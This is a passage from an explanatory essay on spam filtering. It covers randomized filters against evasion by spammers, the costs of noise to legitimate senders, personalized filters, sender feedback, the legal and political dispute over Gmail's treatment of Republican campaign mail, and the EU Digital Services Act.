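There is little evidence from mail filters. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) added randomness both when training a filter and when applying it. In tests on spam and network intrusion data, this made random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, harder to evade. Neither this result nor the experiment by Ke and colleagues, in which people tested by hand, shows what happens when a program sends 130 copies of each draft.

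Lowd and Meek, Chandrasekaran et al. and Qin et al. all attacked models that did not change during the attack. If a provider retrains its filter while a spammer is still averaging its answers, the spammer combines answers from two filters, and the resulting estimate may be wrong for both. The extra queries that noise requires therefore matter mainly because they give the provider more time to retrain.

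With the 34 accounts of the earlier example, the 9,000-test search takes 13 days against a fixed filter. If the filter randomly reverses one verdict in ten and the spammer sends 19 copies of each test, the search takes about eight months. A provider that retrains its filter monthly would not stop the first search but would probably stop the second. But if each test didn't have to wait for the one before, a computer sending at the speed of one of Storm's infected machines could finish all 171,000 tests in 19 hours. Whether the random reversals protect the filter would then depend on how many tests the provider allows before it closes the accounts.

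## What these defences cost legitimate senders and recipients

A provider that adds noise to slow spammers down applies it to everybody's mail. The pharmacist's note to a customer, which contains "pills" and "free", scores 4.6 on the example filter. If it also contained "order", with a weight of +0.1, it would score 4.7. A fixed filter with a threshold of 5 would always deliver it. With noise of ±0.5, the filter would block it whenever the random number was +0.3 or more, which happens 20% of the time.

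Noise also lets through some legitimate mail that the filter would otherwise block. A message that scores 5.3 would never reach the inbox without noise, but with it the message gets through 20% of the time. The mail gained would offset the mail lost if equal amounts of legitimate mail scored just below and just above the threshold. But a working filter gives most legitimate mail low scores, so more of it falls just below. Suppose 400 legitimate messages score between 4.5 and 5 and 100 between 5 and 5.5, while 100 spam messages score in the lower range and 400 in the upper, with all of them spread evenly within each range.

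| Filter | Legitimate messages blocked | Spam messages delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 5, no noise | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold 5, noise of ±0.5 | 175 | 175 |
| Threshold 4.9, no noise | 180 | 80 |

A slightly lower threshold loses about as much real mail as the noise does but delivers less than half as much spam. These figures assume that no spammer has adjusted his mail, so noise is worth having only if it stops enough adjusted spam to make up for the extra spam it lets through.

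Wider noise affects messages with lower scores, where most legitimate mail is. With noise of ±2, the filter blocks the note that scores 4.7 42.5% of the time. It also blocks a quarter of messages that contain "pills" and "click" and score 4.0, which noise of ±0.5 never blocks. This is the main reason to limit the noise to scores near the threshold, even though a spammer can then avoid it by adding a few more good words. Choosing at random among several filters can also block more legitimate mail, since some sets of weights in the 2008 SpamAssassin experiment blocked much more of it than others.

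### Complaints that nobody can reproduce

Suppose the customer reports that the pharmacist's note went to the spam folder. A support engineer who sends the same text again may well conclude that nothing is wrong, because the filter adds fresh noise each time and the note arrives four times out of five. If he lowers the weight of "free" and the note then arrives, he can't tell whether the change helped. He would need to see 14 deliveries in a row, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the filter still blocked 20% of copies.

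The engineer can avoid this if the provider records the random number with each verdict, because he can then rerun the message with the same number or with none. The pharmacist can't rerun her note this way, so if she rewrites it and it arrives, she may credit the new wording, as Goodman and colleagues wanted spammers to do. A spammer can send hundreds of copies to find out whether the wording made the difference, but the pharmacist probably won't.

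Repeatable noise makes complaints easier to investigate but concentrates the harm. Suppose a business sends its customers a note that has a one-in-five chance of being blocked. If the random number depends on the recipient, one customer in five never receives the note, even if the business sends it again. With fresh noise for each copy, only 4% of customers would miss both copies. If the number depends on the text, a fifth of such notes are blocked for every customer.

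### Accuracy and the users who never sort their mail

Personal filters need their users' help. *Combining global and personal anti-spam filtering* (2007), an IBM paper, found that a shared filter "easily outperforms" personal ones under realistic conditions, although Graham had expected personal filters to be more accurate. Combining the two kinds of filter brought a modest further improvement.

The problem is how little mail each person labels. Mueller writes in *Improved spam filtering with per-user bayes databases* that users of the email company FastMail had to report at least 200 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones before a personal filter became effective. Someone who reported five messages a day would need at least 80 days. Until then FastMail used a shared filter. Mueller thought a trained personal filter was better than the shared one but gave no figures. His view is compatible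 with the IBM result if most users never report enough messages to train a personal filter.

In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009), Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues tested a combined filter on 3.2 million messages to 400,000 users of a large mail service. The filter enters each word twice, once as itself and once with the recipient's user ID attached, and adds the two weights. For a user who gets pharmacy mail, "pills" might have a shared weight of +3.0 and a personal weight of −2.5, for a total of +0.5.

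Storing a separate weight for each user and each of 40 million words would take 16 trillion weights. To avoid this, a hash function assigns every shared or personal word to one of a few million slots, and all the words in a slot share one weight. Unrelated words sometimes land in the same slot, but the learning program then tends to give that slot a small weight.

Attenberg and colleagues trained their filters on ten days of mail and tested them on the next four. With each filter set to block 1% of legitimate mail, the combined filter left 30% less spam in inboxes than the shared one. They published only relative figures, so it is unclear how much spam either filter let through. They left purely personal filters out of another test on public mail because performance was "abysmal for many users".

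With enough slots, even users who had labelled nothing got less spam. Attenberg and colleagues explain that the personal weights absorb the unusual preferences of the most active users, so the shared weights can reflect what most people agree on. The combined filter was also less affected by false labels, such as those of spammers who report their own mail as legitimate. With enough slots, it clearly outperformed the shared filter in tests where up to 40% of users labelled their mail at random.

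Combining the filters improves accuracy for nearly everyone, but users who label nothing have no personal weights, so having different filters mainly protects the people who label their mail.

Legitimate senders can also benefit from personal filters. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examines messages that some users consider spam and others want, such as many newsletters. It concludes that even an optimal filter will do badly on such mail if it ignores individual preferences. Adding a small model of each user to a shared filter increased the amount of spam it caught by up to 40%. A shop's newsletter can then reach the subscribers who want it, but the shop can't use its own test mailbox to predict which subscribers those are.

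### What an honest sender can find out

Honest senders, like spammers, get a code when a provider rejects their mail but usually get no notice when it goes to the spam folder. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists the codes that bulk senders receive for breaking Gmail's requirements. Each code identifies a technical fault, such as an unencrypted connection or a failure to prove that the mail comes from the domain it names, and none concerns wording or links. If a code identified the offending word, a spammer could learn in one test what Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed many queries to learn.

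Google publicly advises senders to keep the share of recipients who mark their mail as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Senders can track this rate in a free service, which also rates the reputation of their domain and IP addresses, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*.

These rules are fairly safe to publish because a spammer gains little by reading them. If he proves which domain his mail comes from, the provider can hold complaints against that domain, and he can't lower the complaint rate by adding good words to his messages. The rules resemble SpamAssassin's tests for behaviour that spammers can't easily give up.

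An honest sender may learn equally little from the complaint rate. *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026), a post by the email tool vendor CaptainDNS, points out that the rate counts only messages that reached the inboxes of engaged users. Suppose a shop emails 10,000 subscribers and Gmail puts 9,500 of the messages in the spam folder. If none of the other 500 recipients complains, the shop sees a complaint rate of zero.

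Anyone who sends close to 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts can ask Google to look into a delivery problem if they meet all its requirements. Google doesn't offer this to smaller senders, who also have less data of their own to work from.

### The dispute over political mail

American politicians have pressed hardest for an explanation. After Iqbal and colleagues reported that Gmail had sent far more Republican than Democratic campaign mail to spam in 2020, Republican senators introduced the Political BIAS Emails Act in June 2022. It would have restricted the automatic filtering of campaign mail and required providers to report how much of it they marked as spam. Congress did not pass it.

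The Republican National Committee sued Google the same year, alleging that Gmail had diverted its mail to spam folders for a short period each month from February to September. The district judge called its claims "pure speculation", according to *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). The Federal Election Commission dismissed a Republican complaint about the filter.

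On 16 January 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the Republican National Committee's lawsuit against Google (*Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, 2026). The court reasoned that Google provides filtering as a service to its users, and the committee had said it was not a user. It added that a duty of care towards senders could deter useful spam filtering. The court ruled on the complaint alone, so the case never established how the filter had treated the committee's mail. The ruling is also not a binding precedent.

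In *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, the law blogger Eric Goldman suggests that Republican mail may simply have looked more like spam. TechFreedom, a think tank that filed a brief in the case, argued that Gmail would stop working properly if "any disgruntled third party" could sue over a filtering decision.

On 28 August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025), warned that blocking Republican messages while delivering similar Democratic ones could be an unfair or deceptive practice. He relied on press reports and public comments, not on an FTC investigation, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) notes that the letter didn't announce one. He didn't ask Google to publish its rules. Google replied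 that its filters "apply equally" regardless of ideology, as TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters* reports.

One of Ferguson's sources said that, after weeks of correspondence, Google's support staff had acknowledged that Gmail was marking links to WinRed, a Republican donation platform, as suspicious. A public rule might have revealed this fault. If many campaigns link to the same platform, a single judgement about its address affects all their emails, whatever each one says.

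An opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Blaze, *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (October 2026), describes a study by researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama. They estimate that Gmail's filtering cost Republican fundraising $117 million during two periods in 2025. They also report that delivery returned to normal after Google stopped using an outside blocklist of links in September 2025. Google disputes their methods, and The Blaze concedes that the study doesn't establish political bias as the cause. If the blocklist included a link used in the Republican emails, that would explain the change without any political motive, but outsiders can't confirm this while the filter is secret.

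Google's main concession has been a programme for political senders, announced in August 2026 and due to begin on 8 September. Candidates, parties and political committees must verify their identity and domain and keep their complaint rate below 0.3%. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the programme as an easier way past the spam filter and quotes a Democratic strategist who expects it to flood users with unwanted mail. Cocito (2026) says in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from a campaign-software company, that participants' mail still goes through the filter.

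CaptainDNS finds neither reading fully supported. Google promises no place in the inbox, but it says that suspended senders return to standard filtering, which implies that active senders are treated differently in some way Google doesn't specify. In a pilot that ended in January 2023, participants' bulk mail bypassed the ordinary spam detection, and Gmail relied on recipients' feedback instead. The new programme thus gives political senders a way to improve their chances of reaching the inbox without revealing how the filter works.

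### Giving reasons to senders

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) goes further, requiring hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict something the user has posted. The duty does not apply to spam, which the act calls "deceptive high-volume commercial content". It probably doesn't cover ordinary email filtering either, because the act's preamble lists services for communication between individuals as services that merely transmit information, not as hosting services.

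The exception avoids giving spammers useful feedback, but whether it applies depends on the same judgement an honest sender would want to challenge. A service that mistakes a shop's announcements for deceptive bulk advertising will also conclude that it does not have to explain its decision to the shop.

With an open filter, the pharmacist can test her note, which scored 4.7, on a local copy and replace "free" with "no charge" without having to ask anyone. A spammer can correct his draft in the same way and has more practice. Open rules help her most when the problem is something she didn't know about, such as a link on a blocklist.

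A provider with secret rules could limit this help by explaining verdicts only to senders with a long record under one domain. Storm's pharmacy domains were in use for less than six days on average, so its operators would not have qualified. But a spammer could buy or hijack an established domain, and the explanations he received might help him write mail to send from other addresses.
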